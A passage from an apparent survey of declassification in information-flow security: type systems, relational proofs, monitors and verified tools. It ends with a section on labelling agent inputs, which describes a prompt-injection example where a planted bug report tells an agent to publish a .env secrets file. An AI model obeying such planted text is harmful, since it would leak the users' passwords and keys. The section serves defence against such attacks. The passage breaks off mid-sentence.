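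Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, looks for a middle course. He gives the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. The app may tell its server which region the user is in, but not the exact location, and it can hang in three ways:

- Finding the location may fail where the signal is poor, which reveals a little about where the user is.
- The server may not respond, which reveals nothing about the location.
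- Code supplied by the app's maker may deliberately loop forever if the user is at a particular address.

A developer might reasonably accept the first two but not the third. A progress-insensitive definition allows all three, and a fully progress-sensitive one forbids the first and the third.

Cecchetti extends the idea of robustness to cover progress. He first defines leakage-free progress, which requires that the visible events so far determine whether another visible event will follow. A program that prints its secret and stops has this property, because it leaks through what it prints rather than through its progress. Progress-sensitive noninterference is exactly progress-insensitive noninterference together with leakage-free progress. Nonmalleable progress leakage relaxes leakage-free progress just as nonmalleable information flow relaxes noninterference. It allows a program to leak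 through its progress, but attackers mustn't control the leak, and secrets mustn't affect how much control attackers have over trusted progress.

The difference shows in a program like

```
while u = s do skip;
p := declassify(z)
```

where `u` is public and untrusted, and `s` and `z` are secret. The attacker has no influence over the declassification of `z`, so a progress-insensitive version of robustness accepts the program. But the loop hangs exactly when `u` equals `s`, which lets the attacker test a guess at `s` on every run. If the system restarts automatically after a hang, the attacker can keep guessing. Nonmalleable progress leakage rules this out.

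To enforce the property, Cecchetti adds a progress-downgrade command, which runs a piece of code and then openly releases the fact that the code finished. The type checker gives each piece of code a nontermination label, which records the levels of secrecy and trust for information about whether the code finishes. A progress downgrade is legal only if that information is at least as trusted as it is secret, the same rule as for data.

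In the map app, whether the location lookup finishes is secret but trusted, because the app's maker can't influence it. The developer may downgrade it and then contact the server. A loop in the maker's code that depends on the exact location has a secret and untrusted nontermination label, so the checker rejects the downgrade. The maker's code may still loop over a public list of attractions, because whether that loop finishes is public.

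Cecchetti's algorithm automatically inserts these commands wherever they are needed. It provably finds a safe placement whenever one exists. Removing any command it inserts would make the type checker reject the program, so the commands show a reviewer where the program's progress may leak information. Rocq has checked all the paper's theorems.

The paper's small language handles only numbers and leaves out ordinary declassify and endorse commands, though Cecchetti expects that adding them would be straightforward but would make the proofs longer. The observer in the model also can't measure time, so a loop that delays the next output by an hour doesn't count as a leak, although one that runs forever does.

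## Restricting where and when release happens

A network encryption device must leave message headers unencrypted so that switches along the route can read them. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, uses such a device to illustrate a policy about the route that information takes. Messages enter the device in plaintext on its red side and leave for the network on its black side. Information may pass from red to black only through two components, one that encrypts the message bodies and another, the bypass, that carries the headers.

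Denning's rules can't express this policy. They require that if information may flow from red to the encryption component and from there to black, it may also flow directly from red to black. Policies without this requirement are called intransitive. The usual example for declassification has a secret level H, a public level L and a declassifier level D. Information may flow from H to D and from D to L, but not directly from H to L.

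### Intransitive noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's original test, which deletes the commands of every user who is not allowed to affect L, is too strict for this policy. Suppose H writes a report and D releases a summary of it. Deleting H's commands changes the summary, so the test rejects a flow that the policy allows.

In the 1980s, Haigh and Young proposed deleting a command from H only if no command from D comes after it. Rushby made this precise with a procedure that goes through the commands from last to first and keeps a set of the levels that can still influence L. The set starts as {L}. If a command comes from a level that may flow directly to some member of the set, the procedure keeps the command and adds its level to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the command. Suppose H writes a report, D releases a summary, and H then writes an appendix:

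| Command, last first | Level | Flows directly to a member of the set? | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write appendix | H | No | Delete | {L} |
| Release summary | D | Yes, to L | Keep | {L, D} |
| Write report | H | Yes, to D | Keep | {L, D, H} |

*A system is secure if, for every sequence of commands and every level, an observer at that level sees the same output after the full sequence as after the shortened one.*

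The public may therefore see effects of the report but not of the appendix, which H wrote after the release. Rushby proved that this definition agrees with ordinary noninterference whenever the policy is transitive. Access permissions can enforce this definition. H may write where D reads, and D may write where L reads, but H may not write where L reads. The policy doesn't limit what D passes on. Rushby treats specifying what components like D must do as a separate problem.

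van der Meyden objected that Haigh and Young's definition allows some flows that an intransitive policy is meant to forbid. In particular, it can leak the order of events. Suppose there are two secret users, H1 and H2, each with a separate declassifier, D1 and D2. H1 may send information only to D1, and H2 only to D2, while both declassifiers may send information to L. Now compare two sequences of commands:

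```
h1, h2, d1, d2
h2, h1, d1, d2
```

Rushby's procedure keeps all four commands in both cases, so the definition lets L see different outputs and learn whether H1 or H2 acted first. But neither declassifier knows the order, and they couldn't work it out by pooling their knowledge. Van der Meyden (2008) states the principle behind the objection in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*: whatever an agent knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the agents who can affect that agent.

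Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, set out the stricter definition that van der Meyden proposed, called TA-security. It gives each level u a record, ta, of the most that u may know. The record starts empty. When level X issues a command a after the sequence α,

ta_u(α a) = (ta_u(α), ta_X(α), a) if X may flow to u, and ta_u(α) otherwise.

The command adds to u's record both itself and everything X was allowed to know at that moment. A system is TA-secure if any two sequences that give u the same record also give u the same output. In the example, D1's record contains only `h1` and D2's contains only `h2`. L receives both records, and they are the same for the two sequences, so L's output may not reveal the order of `h1` and `h2`.

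Rushby also gave a proof method that checks a system one step at a time. Van der Meyden showed that every system it verifies satisfies the stricter definition, so the objection does not invalidate existing proofs that use this method. Several large projects have verified intransitive policies for separation kernels, small operating-system cores that keep components apart.

### Locality in the code

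An intransitive policy restricts the route information can take between levels, but a reviewer also needs to know which lines of a program can release it. In 2004, Heiko Mantel and David Sands combined restrictions on both. Their policies have an ordinary lattice and a separate list of exceptions, such as "H may be released to L", and only marked assignments may use an exception.

The second restriction is harder to define than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands compare two definitions on this program, where `h`, `h1` and `h2` are secret:

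```
if h = 0 then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)
```

Both assignments are marked, but the test of `h` is not. If an observer already knows that `h1` is 3 and `h2` is 8, seeing 3 in `l` reveals that `h` is 0. A definition by Mads Dam accepts the program, but Mantel and Sands's rejects it.

Mantel and Sands compare two runs step by step, and after each step they require the remaining code to be secure from every possible memory. After the test, one run still has to release `h1` and the other `h2`. Starting both from the same memory, with 3 in `h1` and 8 in `h2`, gives different outputs although no secret differs. The difference can only come from the earlier test. To satisfy the definition, the programmer has to mark the test too:

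```
l0 := declassify(h = 0);
if l0 then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)
```

This version reveals just as much, but a reviewer who reads only the declassify commands can now see all of it.

Some languages mark a whole block of code instead of one assignment. In the notation of Almeida Matos and Cederquist (2019), in *Information Flow in a Distributed Security Setting*, `flow F in M` permits the extra flows F while the code M runs. A program might use it only for authenticated users:

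```
if authenticated then (flow F in M) else N
```

The matching guarantee, called non-disclosure, is that every flow complies with the declarations in force at that step. It doesn't limit the declarations, so a program can declare that everything may flow everywhere and still satisfy non-disclosure. Almeida Matos and Cederquist therefore add a separate condition for programs that move between computers. Each computer sets its own policy on allowed flows, and a program may declare only flows allowed by the computer it is currently running on.

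### Attacker knowledge and gradual release

Comparing runs step by step can obscure what an attacker actually learns. In 2007, Aslan Askarov and Andrei Sabelfeld defined security in terms of attacker knowledge instead. For a sequence of outputs o,

*K(o) is the set of initial memories that agree with the actual one on public data and from which the program can produce o.*

The smaller K is, the more the attacker knows. Noninterference requires that K never shrink as the program runs. Gradual release, Askarov and Sabelfeld's condition for programs that declassify, allows K to shrink only at release events, which are the outputs of declassify commands.

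Gradual release catches the leak that naive release missed, in which a program checks a password `h` and then publishes an unrelated secret `k`. Suppose `h` is a four-digit code and `k` has ten possible values, so the attacker starts with 100,000 possible memories. If the program rejects the guess, 99,990 remain. Gradual release allows this reduction because it happens at a declassify command. Publishing `k` then cuts the number to 9,999, and the program fails because this happens at an ordinary assignment.

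But gradual release doesn't limit what the attacker learns at a release event. For example, the birthday program from Schoepe and colleagues releases the day of birth for anyone born after 2000 and the month for everyone else. Suppose an attacker sees only the released value and already knows that the person was born between 1926 and 2025. If the program prints 23, which can't be a month, the attacker learns that the person was born after 2000, which narrows the possible birth years from 100 to 25. The program still satisfies gradual release because the attacker learns this at a declassify command.

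If the program prints 5, the number could be a day or a month, and all 100 years remain possible, but some become less likely. If every year, every month and every day from 1 to 31 was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person was born after 2000 falls from 25% to about 11%. A definition based on sets of possible memories counts a year as possible however unlikely it has become.

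### Combining where with what

Delimited release, which restricts what a program may reveal, rejects the birthday program, whose escape hatches are `birthDay` and `birthMonth`. If two people were born on 23 May, one in 1990 and one in 2004, the program's initial memories for them agree on both hatches. Delimited release therefore requires the same output for both, but the program prints 5 for one person and 23 for the other.

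Delimited release has the opposite weakness. It accepts a program that publishes a permitted value through an unmarked line, as in the earlier example that releases `h * h` and has its only declassify command in dead code. Gradual release rejects that program because the attacker's knowledge grows at an ordinary assignment. Requiring both conditions therefore catches both leaks:

| Program | Gradual release | Delimited release | Both |
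|---|---|---|---|
| Average salary, declassified | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Birthday program | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unmarked release of `h * h` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The two conditions still don't tie each release to its own hatch. Consider

```
h1 := h2;
l := declassify(h1);
m := declassify(h2)
```

The second line is marked as a release of `h1` but publishes the initial value of `h2`. Gradual release accepts the program because the attacker learns only at marked lines. Delimited release accepts it because `h2` is a hatch too. Askarov and Sabelfeld's localized delimited release, also from 2007, rejects it. In outline, the definition requires that at every point in a run the attacker has learned no more than the initial values of the hatches the run has already reached. When the program prints `l`, it has reached only the hatch `h1`, so it may not yet reveal anything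 about `h2`.

Mantel and Reinhard define one condition for "where" and separate ones for "what", and prove that a single type system enforces them all. Their "where" condition compares runs much as Mantel and Sands do, so it rejects the birthday program on its own. However, it would accept `l := declassify(birthYear)`, which only a "what" condition can rule out.

Mantel and Reinhard illustrate the combination with an email filter. The filter checks mail from the network for malware, publishes the result for statistics, and forwards the mail to the user's mail reader. The "where" policy requires all mail to pass through the filter on its way to the reader. The escape hatches let the reader learn the mail itself but let the public learn only whether it contains malware. Both are needed, because the "where" policy alone would let the filter publish whole emails, and the escape hatches alone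 would let mail reach the reader unchecked. The example program also holds back infected mail, but guaranteeing this would require a more detailed policy.

### Release after an event

Many releases are acceptable only after an event, such as a payment. Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers's noninterference "until" attaches the condition to the data. A variable's annotation lists, in order, the levels its contents may move to and the condition for each move. For example, an item in a shop could be secret at first and become public once `paid` is true. Until then, the program must satisfy noninterference for the item.

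Chong and Myers defined this guarantee only for programs that pass a basic type checker. Like other definitions with a built-in checker, it therefore fails semantic consistency and conservativity. Sabelfeld and Sands considered removing this requirement. The resulting definition satisfies conservativity and, apart from some anomalies, semantic consistency, but it fails monotonicity and non-occlusion, which the original satisfied.

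Attacker knowledge gives another way to write the condition. Balliu and colleagues use a logic that combines time with knowledge, in which the rule for the shop would be:

*At every moment when `paid` is false, every value of `item` is still possible as far as the attacker can tell.*

The purchase program introduced at the start satisfies this rule, since it prints 0 for every item until the customer has paid. The model assumes that the attacker remembers all earlier outputs, so if the shop refunds the payment and sets `paid` to false again, the attacker still knows the item and the program violates the rule. To allow refunds, the policy would need the condition "if the customer has never paid".

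### Flow Locks

Niklas Broberg and David Sands's Flow Locks, introduced in 2006, generalise such conditions. A lock is a flag that the program can open and close, and a policy lists which locks must be open before someone may see the data. In the conference example from Menz and colleagues, the policy on each accepted paper is

{published} ⇒ public

and the program can release the list with

```
if today > pubDate then
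    open published in out := acceptedPapers
```

Without the `open` command, the type checker rejects the assignment to the public variable `out`. But it accepts a program that opens the lock without testing the date first, so a reviewer still has to examine every place where a lock opens.

Combined data has all the locks of its parts. If the reviews have a lock called `reviewsOut`, a web page that combines papers with reviews has the policy {published, reviewsOut} ⇒ public. Combining policies this way plays the same role as the join in Denning's lattice.

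The security definition is based on attacker knowledge and considers many possible attackers. Each attacker has a set of locks, called a capability, and may see anything that those locks protect. When the program produces a visible output, the attacker may learn something new only if some lock outside this capability is open. The program must be secure against every possible attacker. One of these has every lock except the one that should have been open, so a release with the wrong lock open violates the definition for that attacker.

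The same test detects the birthday leak if one lock protects the day and month and another, which stays closed, protects the year. An attacker who has the first lock already knows, say, that the birthday is 23 May, so opening that lock should reveal nothing new to them. But the program prints 23 for someone born in 2004 and 5 for someone born in 1990, which reveals something about the year, so it fails the test.

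Locks can themselves leak information. If the conference software opens `published` as soon as the committee agrees, anyone who can tell that the lock is open learns that the decisions are final. Paralocks, Broberg and Sands's extension from 2010, lets programs test whether a lock is open:

```
when published then out := x else skip
```

The choice of branch depends on the lock, so the lock needs a policy that says who may know its state.

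Policies between levels raise a similar problem when they change over time, for example after a promotion or a revoked permission. Eggert and van der Meyden show that such a policy can be ambiguous. One can read it as a list of permitted flows or as a list of prohibited ones, and a system may be secure under one reading but not the other. The two readings are equivalent exactly when the policy satisfies a condition called locality, which concerns what each agent may know about the current state of the policy.

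### When programs pass functions as values

In many languages, a program can store a function in a variable or pass it to another function. Menz and colleagues found that the earlier definitions of "where" and "when" declassification do not work properly in such languages. Those definitions attach labels to memory locations and check for leaks only while code runs. A function that the program has not yet called is a value, so it counts as secure under these definitions whatever its code does.

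Take a function that ignores its argument and copies a secret into a public variable:

```
f(x) = (l := h)
```

The earlier definitions accept `f` because it hasn't run, and they also accept it as an argument. They correctly reject the call `f(f)`, which runs the code and publishes `h`. The definitions therefore aren't compositional, since combining two parts that each count as secure can produce an insecure program. A library's author can't prove it secure once for all users, so each user has to recheck its code as part of their own program.

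Type checkers work part by part, but they reject some harmless code. Menz and colleagues give the example of an online shop that sets one shipping fee for customers abroad and another for local customers. Both branches also set a public variable `costs_set` to true, so the variable reveals nothing about where the customer lives. Most type checkers still reject the code, because a public assignment depends on a secret test. Someone then has to prove this part secure directly from the definition and combine that proof with the type checker's results, which requires a compositional definition.

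Under their definition, two functions are indistinguishable if they behave indistinguishably whenever they receive indistinguishable arguments. A program is secure if it is indistinguishable from itself when run with different secrets. The function `f` is therefore insecure even before anyone calls it, because calling it with different values of `h` writes different values to `l`.

The comparison of two runs ends at a relevant declassification, which Menz and colleagues define as a pair of matching steps that meets these requirements:

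- Both steps produce something that the attacker under consideration can see.
- The attacker can tell the two results apart.
- In both runs, a lock outside the attacker's capability is open.

The need for visibility shows in a program that copies a secret twice. Here `m` is protected by a lock that stays closed, and `l` is public:

```
open lock_h in m := h;
l := h
```

The first line is a permitted release into `m`, but a public attacker can't see `m`. If this release counted as relevant for that attacker, the comparison would stop there and miss the leak on the second line.

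Stopping after a visible release doesn't hide later leaks either, because the definition considers every pair of runs. In

```
open lock in l := h;
l2 := h2
```

let `l2` be public and let the same lock protect `h` and `h2`. Take two runs in which `h` is 1 both times, but `h2` is 2 in one and 0 in the other. The first line writes 1 in both runs, so the attacker can't tell them apart and the declassification isn't relevant for this pair. The comparison continues and finds the leak of `h2`. Naive release would have excused every pair at the first line, whatever the values were.

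Menz and colleagues extend Flow Locks' definition to cover their language. They prove that every program that satisfies their own definition also satisfies the extended one, as long as the program doesn't store functions in memory. The converse is false, because Flow Locks' definition accepts functions such as `f`, which theirs rejects. Their definition is therefore stricter, so making it compositional didn't weaken the guarantee.

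Stored functions are restricted because they can violate an assumption of definitions based on attacker knowledge, that if A looks like B and B looks like C, then A looks like C. This can happen when a definition ignores leaks through nontermination. A function that runs forever returns no result to compare, so it looks like a function that returns 5 and also like one that returns 6, although those two look different from each other. The knowledge-based definition can then reject even `l := l`, where `l` is public and holds a function. Menz and colleagues' own definition accepts it.

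Their definition is also stricter than necessary in some cases. If a program legitimately declassifies `h` and then copies `h` to another public variable with the lock closed, the definition rejects the second copy, although the value is already public. The definition uses fresh memories after each step, so it doesn't track what the program has already released. Menz and colleagues expect that tracking the contents of memory could remove this limitation.

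## Checking programs against a release policy

A definition of safe release compares a program's behaviour on every pair of starting memories specified by the policy. Testing every pair is infeasible, since three 32-bit salaries alone have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. A tool therefore has to analyse the program's code before it runs, monitor the program while it runs, or do both. Chong calls these approaches static, dynamic and hybrid enforcement.

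The average-salary program shows how they differ. Its policy lets the public learn the average of three salaries and nothing else about them:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

A good method should accept this program and reject the laundering attack, which copies `h1` into `h2` and `h3` just before the same line.

### A security type system

The type system that Sabelfeld and Myers built for delimited release goes through the program one command at a time. It keeps the usual rule for assignments, which allows `v := e` if

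(label of `e`) ⊕ pc → (label of `v`),

where pc is the program-counter label. The declassify rule gives `declassify(e)` the label L whatever the label of `e`, so the assignment to `avg` passes because L ⊕ L → L.

Declassifying an expression doesn't lower the program-counter label, pc. The type system therefore rejects the birthday program, which tests the secret birth year and then releases either the day or the month. The test raises pc to H, so neither branch may assign to a public variable.

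These two rules alone would accept the salary attack. To catch it, the checker also collects two sets for each piece of code c: U(c), the variables that c updates, and D(c), the variables inside its declassify commands. It allows one piece of code to follow another only if

U(c₁) ∩ D(c₂) = ∅.

The checker rejects the attack because it updates `h2` and `h3` and then declassifies an expression that contains both. A loop may not update any variable that appears in an expression it declassifies, even if the update comes later in the code, because code late in one pass runs before code early in the next. A single purchase from the electronic wallet passes because it tests the balance before reducing it, but the same purchase inside a loop fails.

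The types guarantee delimited release, but they also reject some programs that satisfy it. Suppose a program merges two salaries before taking the average:

```
h1 := h1 + h2; h2 := 0;
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

The total is the same as before, so the program reveals only the average. The type system rejects it anyway, because it updates `h1` and `h2` before declassifying them.

Banerjee and colleagues consider a general ban on such updates impractical. A customer wants to use an electronic wallet many times, and each purchase has to reduce the balance that the next one tests. They suggest dividing a run into sessions and letting each hatch refer to the values at the start of its session, but they leave the details to later work.

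A mistake in a type checker could let any leak through. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues (2008), in *Report on safe information release*, therefore count the checker as part of the trusted code. They describe a way to build a type system for declassification from one for noninterference, reusing the existing correctness proof. Some of them had already used the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq, to verify a noninterference checker for part of Java's bytecode. They expected the extension to declassification to be simple in principle but to need a fair amount of bookkeeping.

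### Proving agreement between two runs

Self-composition turns the two-run definition into a question about one longer program. The tool appends a copy of the program with every variable renamed, and the policy becomes an assumption about the starting values:

```
assume (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3 = (k1 + k2 + k3) / 3;
avg  := (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3;
avg2 := (k1 + k2 + k3) / 3;
assert avg = avg2
```

An ordinary program verifier can now try to prove the last line for all starting values. It succeeds here and for the program that merges two salaries. For the attack, the last line is equivalent to `h1 = k1`, which doesn't follow from the assumption, since swapping two salaries gives a counterexample.

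Since the copy doubles the number of variables, the verifier has many more states to search. *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* reduces the cost by storing the first copy's outputs and comparing them with the second copy's as they appear, which made verification about 41% cheaper in its tests. On 14 small programs, the tool's verdict always matched the "where" definition it was meant to enforce. The paper also ran two existing type systems on these programs, one for Mantel and Reinhard's "where" condition and one for gradual release. Each rejected three programs that its own definition accepts. Both rejected this one:

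```
h2 := 0;
if h1 then l := declassify(h2) else l := 0
```

It always prints 0, but a label checker finds a public assignment that depends on a secret test.

The tool took less than 40 milliseconds per program, with every variable limited to the values 0 to 7. It can miss a leak if the range is too small, because the two runs that would expose the leak may need larger values. The leaks in these examples all showed up with variables of one or two bits, but that is little evidence of how large a range a real program would need.

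Relational Hoare logic reaches the same conclusions without running a second copy. In ordinary Hoare logic, the triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. In the relational version, P and Q describe a pair of runs. Banerjee and colleagues write A(e), for agreement, when the expression e has the same value in both. The salary policy becomes a precondition:

{A((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)} `avg := (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3` {A(avg)}

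If two runs agree on the average at the start, they must agree on `avg` at the end. To prove this, one works backwards from the postcondition and replaces each assigned variable with the expression assigned to it. Replacing `avg` gives exactly the precondition, so the proof is finished after one step. The attack takes three:

| Point in the attack | What the two runs must agree on |
|---|---|
| At the end | avg |
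| Before the average is computed | (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3 |
| Before `h3 := h1` | (h1 + h2 + h1) / 3 |
| Before `h2 := h1` | (h1 + h1 + h1) / 3, which is h1 |

The proof fails because the policy guarantees agreement on the average but not on `h1`. The last row shows the reviewer what the attack publishes. For the program that merges two salaries, the same steps lead back to the original average, so the proof succeeds.

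The logic also handles code that briefly stores a secret in its result. Banerjee and Naumann give the example `result := secret; result := (guess = pwd)`, where the second assignment overwrites the secret. Most type systems reject this program, but the logic can prove it safe for an observer who sees only the final value of `result`.

van Delft and Bubel avoid comparing runs at all. Their program logic records, as a formula, how each variable depends on the starting values. It can then work out that `x = y - y` doesn't depend on `y`, where a simpler analysis would note that `y` appears in the expression and report a flow.

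### Types for most of the code, proof for the rest

Proofs take more work than type checking, so Banerjee and colleagues reserve them for the commands that declassify. In their main example, a clinic's bookkeeper sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurance representative. The policy allows the release of the diagnosis but not the doctor's notes, and only if:

- the record is the most recent one and a doctor has committed it as final;
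- the program has logged the release;
- both the bookkeeper and the representative have valid credentials.

The method passes an ordinary type checker except for one assignment, which copies the diagnosis into the insurer's record. The programmer marks that assignment as a declassification and attaches the policy to it. A relational proof shows that the assignment reveals only the diagnosis, and ordinary verification shows that the policy's conditions hold on every path to the assignment. For example, an `if` statement tests whether the record is final, and a call just before the release writes the log entry. The credentials are a precondition of the method, so the verifier must check them at every call to the method.

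Banerjee and colleagues prove that the combination is sound, meaning that an observer learns about the secrets only at marked assignments, and no more than the attached policies allow. The proof covers a simple language without procedures or shared objects, and they sketch the extension to object-oriented programs like the clinic's.

### What a monitor can establish from one run

A run-time monitor can block or change an output before anyone receives it. But it observes only the current run, and delimited release is a property of pairs of runs. If all three employees earn 40,000, the honest program and the attack both print 40,000, so a monitor that checks only inputs and outputs can't tell them apart.

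Comparing the output with the permitted average fails for the same reason. Schoepe and colleagues warn that, in their setting, if the permitted average is 42, an insecure program might release some other secret that also happens to be 42.

A monitor does better if it records how the program computed each value. It then records the legitimate program's output as (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3 and the attack's output as (h1 + h1 + h1) / 3, where h1, h2 and h3 are the initial values of the salaries. The monitor can release the first output and block the second, even when both equal 40,000.

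Branches are harder to monitor, because a record of the commands that ran doesn't contain the skipped assignment that causes the leak in Fenton's counterexample. The monitor needs either an analysis of the branch not taken or a conservative rule, such as blocking public output after any test of a secret. Blocking can also leak information, because an observer who sees a run stop may be able to work out which secret caused it. Banerjee and colleagues also list slower programs, label creep and the risk that a security exception interrupts legitimate work as drawbacks of tracking labels at run time.

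A monitor can therefore guarantee a two-run property only by enforcing a stricter rule on every run, one that implies the property. Observing a thousand harmless runs would not be enough to show that the program is secure.

Biskup, Tadros and Zarouali (2017), in *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows*, combine a type system with a monitor. The type system ensures that information leaves the protected part of the program only through declassify commands. At each of these commands, the monitor works out what the recipient could infer from the new value, earlier answers and assumed background knowledge together. If the recipient could become certain of something the policy protects, the monitor releases a vaguer value instead.

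Suppose the recipient already knows that two of the three employees earn 40,000 and 50,000. An exact average of 40,000 would reveal that the third earns 30,000. If the monitor instead reports "between 35,000 and 45,000", the third salary could be anything from 15,000 to 45,000. But the monitor must not give a range only when the third salary is 30,000, because the recipient could then infer that salary from getting a range.

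This policy specifies what must stay secret, whereas an escape hatch specifies what may be released. Unlike delimited release, it can take account of what a recipient already knows, but its protection depends on how accurate the assumption about that knowledge is. Biskup and colleagues prove that their design enforces the policy for a restricted set of programming constructs, and have built a version for Java.

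### Jif and CoCon

The best-known practical checker is Jif, in which programmers add owner-and-reader labels to Java variables and methods. Developers have used it for substantial programs, including the Civitas electronic voting system and a protocol for playing online poker without a trusted dealer. Jif checks that code has the owner's authority to declassify, but it doesn't compare the released expression with an escape hatch, so the salary attack can compile if it runs with that authority. Banerjee and colleagues cite Jif as a practical tool and other checkers as formally validated.

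Sudeep Kanav, Peter Lammich and Andrei Popescu wrote the core of CoCon, a conference management system, in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. They then translated the verified core automatically into executable code. Each CoCon policy limits what users may learn and specifies an event that lifts the limit. They proved, for example, that a group of users can learn nothing about a paper's content beyond the last uploaded version unless one of them is an author. Another application would need its own proofs, and the web interface around CoCon's core is trusted rather than verified.

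### VERONICA

Concurrent programs are harder to check because one thread can change data while another is releasing it. VERONICA, a logic by Schoepe and colleagues, handles this by annotating every statement with what is true whenever that statement runs, for example that the thread holds a lock or that a shared buffer contains public data.

The user first proves the annotations with standard methods for concurrent programs. The user can then assume them in the security proof and check each thread separately. To release an average, for instance, the user shows that the declassified expression equals the permitted average in every state that satisfies the annotation, which rules out the accidental match at 42.

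One example program releases a secret only after showing it to the user and receiving confirmation, as some desktop systems do when someone copies a file out of a protected area. Isabelle has checked all the results. Schoepe and colleagues say that verifying correct annotations takes little effort for experienced Isabelle users, but most programmers don't have that experience. They include a basic tool that suggests annotations, and they used an external verifier for C on one example. The guarantee assumes that the attacker is passive and can't measure time, and that threads take turns in a fixed, public order.

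### DepSec's hatch builders

*A Dependently Typed Library for Static Information-Flow Control in Idris* (Gregersen, Thomsen and Askarov, 2019) presents DepSec, a library that needs no new language or compiler. In Idris, a type can depend on a value, and a function can require a proof as an argument. DepSec uses these features to let untrusted code declassify data under conditions that trusted code has set.

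Trusted code calls a hatch builder with a condition and gets back a declassifying function. Untrusted code can call that function only with a proof that the condition holds. In a sealed-bid auction, the proof must show that the bid is in the log and that no other bid is higher. The untrusted auction code can publish the winning bid but none of the others. Proving this took about 40 lines. For the salary program, the condition would be that the number is the average of the listed salaries.

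Other hatches work only after a given time, only with the authority of the data's owner, or only a fixed number of times. A password hatch with a fixed number of uses has the number of remaining attempts in its type, so a program that makes too many guesses doesn't compile.

Idris also has to check that untrusted code always terminates, because otherwise a definition that refers endlessly to itself could pass as a proof of anything. Gregersen and colleagues rebuilt part of a conference manager in about 300 lines, half of which define and verify the lattice of labels. Their soundness proof covers the core library but not declassification, and nobody has yet proved what an observer can learn from a program that uses the hatches.

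### Enclave partitioning for LLVM

The other systems require code in a particular language or a hand-built proof. In *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM*, Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) work on LLVM code, the intermediate form into which compilers translate C, C++ and Rust. They aim to split a program so that the parts handling secrets run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. An enclave doesn't stop the code inside it from sending secrets out, so the split also needs information-flow control.

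In Nuzzo and colleagues' main example, a login program compares a submitted one-time code with the expected one inside the enclave. A single declassify command releases the answer, accept or reject. They prove that well-typed programs satisfy gradual release, even against an attacker who can read all the memory outside the enclave.

A tool called Inferno infers the labels for a whole program from a few starting annotations. The programs it was tested on needed at most one annotation for each level of confidentiality, and Inferno took less than ten minutes on each. One of them was the encryption library OpenSSL, which has about 426,000 LLVM instructions. Inferno labeled only 0.16% of those instructions secret.

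However, the theorems don't fully cover the tools. The proofs assume that a pointer can't cross from public memory into secret memory, but the partitioning tool doesn't enforce this. The tool also accepts some kinds of instruction that the theory doesn't handle, such as exceptions. Nuzzo and colleagues haven't proved that the split program behaves the same as the original, though their tests suggest that it does.

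Gradual release also gives a weaker guarantee than delimited release. It restricts where a program reveals information, so the salary attack satisfies this condition. Two runs that release the same value of `h1` look the same to the attacker.

### Annotation and auditing in practice

One annotation per level is a small burden, but that figure includes only the labels that mark where secrets enter. When Inferno finds a conflict, such as public code calling a function that returns a secret, the developer must choose whether to declassify the result, make the calling code secret, or split the function into public and secret versions. Declassifying is often the quickest way to remove the error, and how often developers choose it matters more for security than the number of starting labels.

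There is little evidence on whether reviewers can find flaws by reading only the declassify commands. The clinic's method and the login program each contain one declassification, but both are illustrations. The LLVM evaluation mainly measures the size of the enclave, the traffic across its boundary and running time. None of these systems comes with a controlled trial in which reviewers look for planted flaws this way.

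Theory suggests what such a trial might find. For programs in Kanniwadi and Myers's language, a reviewer can use their theorem to know where to look, but what the reviewer can learn from the marked line depends on the checker. In the salary attack, the declassify command is identical to the one in the honest program. This is harmless under delimited release, because the checker has already ensured that the expression uses the salaries' initial values. With Jif or the LLVM tools, the reviewer has to trace each variable in the expression back through the program to find out what it holds when the command runs.

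### Is the policy the right one?

Every method also assumes that the policy is correct. VERONICA's last example shows how much can depend on that assumption. One thread reads secret numbers and keeps a running total, and another publishes their average. The policy permits this once the program has read a minimum number of inputs, and a third thread raises that minimum from time to time. Schoepe and colleagues prove that the program complies with the policy.

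Suppose the numbers are salaries and the minimum is 5. The policy allows the program to publish the average after five salaries and again after six, so an attacker can compute the sixth salary from the two averages (a differencing attack). If the minimum starts at zero, the policy allows the program to publish the average of a single salary, which is the salary itself. A proof checker would accept the releases in both cases because the policy allows them, so a person has to find these flaws in the policy.

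## Information-flow labels in language-model agents

The checkers described so far examine existing code. An AI agent gets its next step from a language model, which has no assignments or branches for a type system to follow. The usual approach is to assume that the model may mix its inputs in any way, and to put the labels and checks in the ordinary program around the model.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

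That program keeps a history of the conversation, which begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. At each step it sends the history to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call names a function, such as `read_emails` or `send_message`, and supplies its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history to the model. Because the model only produces text requesting an action, the program can inspect each request and refuse it. The most important requests are calls to sinks, which are tools that send data out of the system or cause some other effect.

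A language model receives instructions and tool results as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. An attacker files an ordinary-looking report. At the end of it, the attacker claims that a maintainer has authorised access to the project's secrets and asks the agent to post the contents of `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, as a public comment. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Models refuse many such requests, but the keys become public if the agent complies even once. The attacker has then used untrusted data to control a release, which robust declassification is meant to prevent.

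### Why labels spread

Any part of a model's input can affect any part of its output, so without further analysis, the only safe label for the output is the join of the labels of everything in the input.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about securing agents, shows the effect on a user called Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, so only Alex and Priya may read it. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes is

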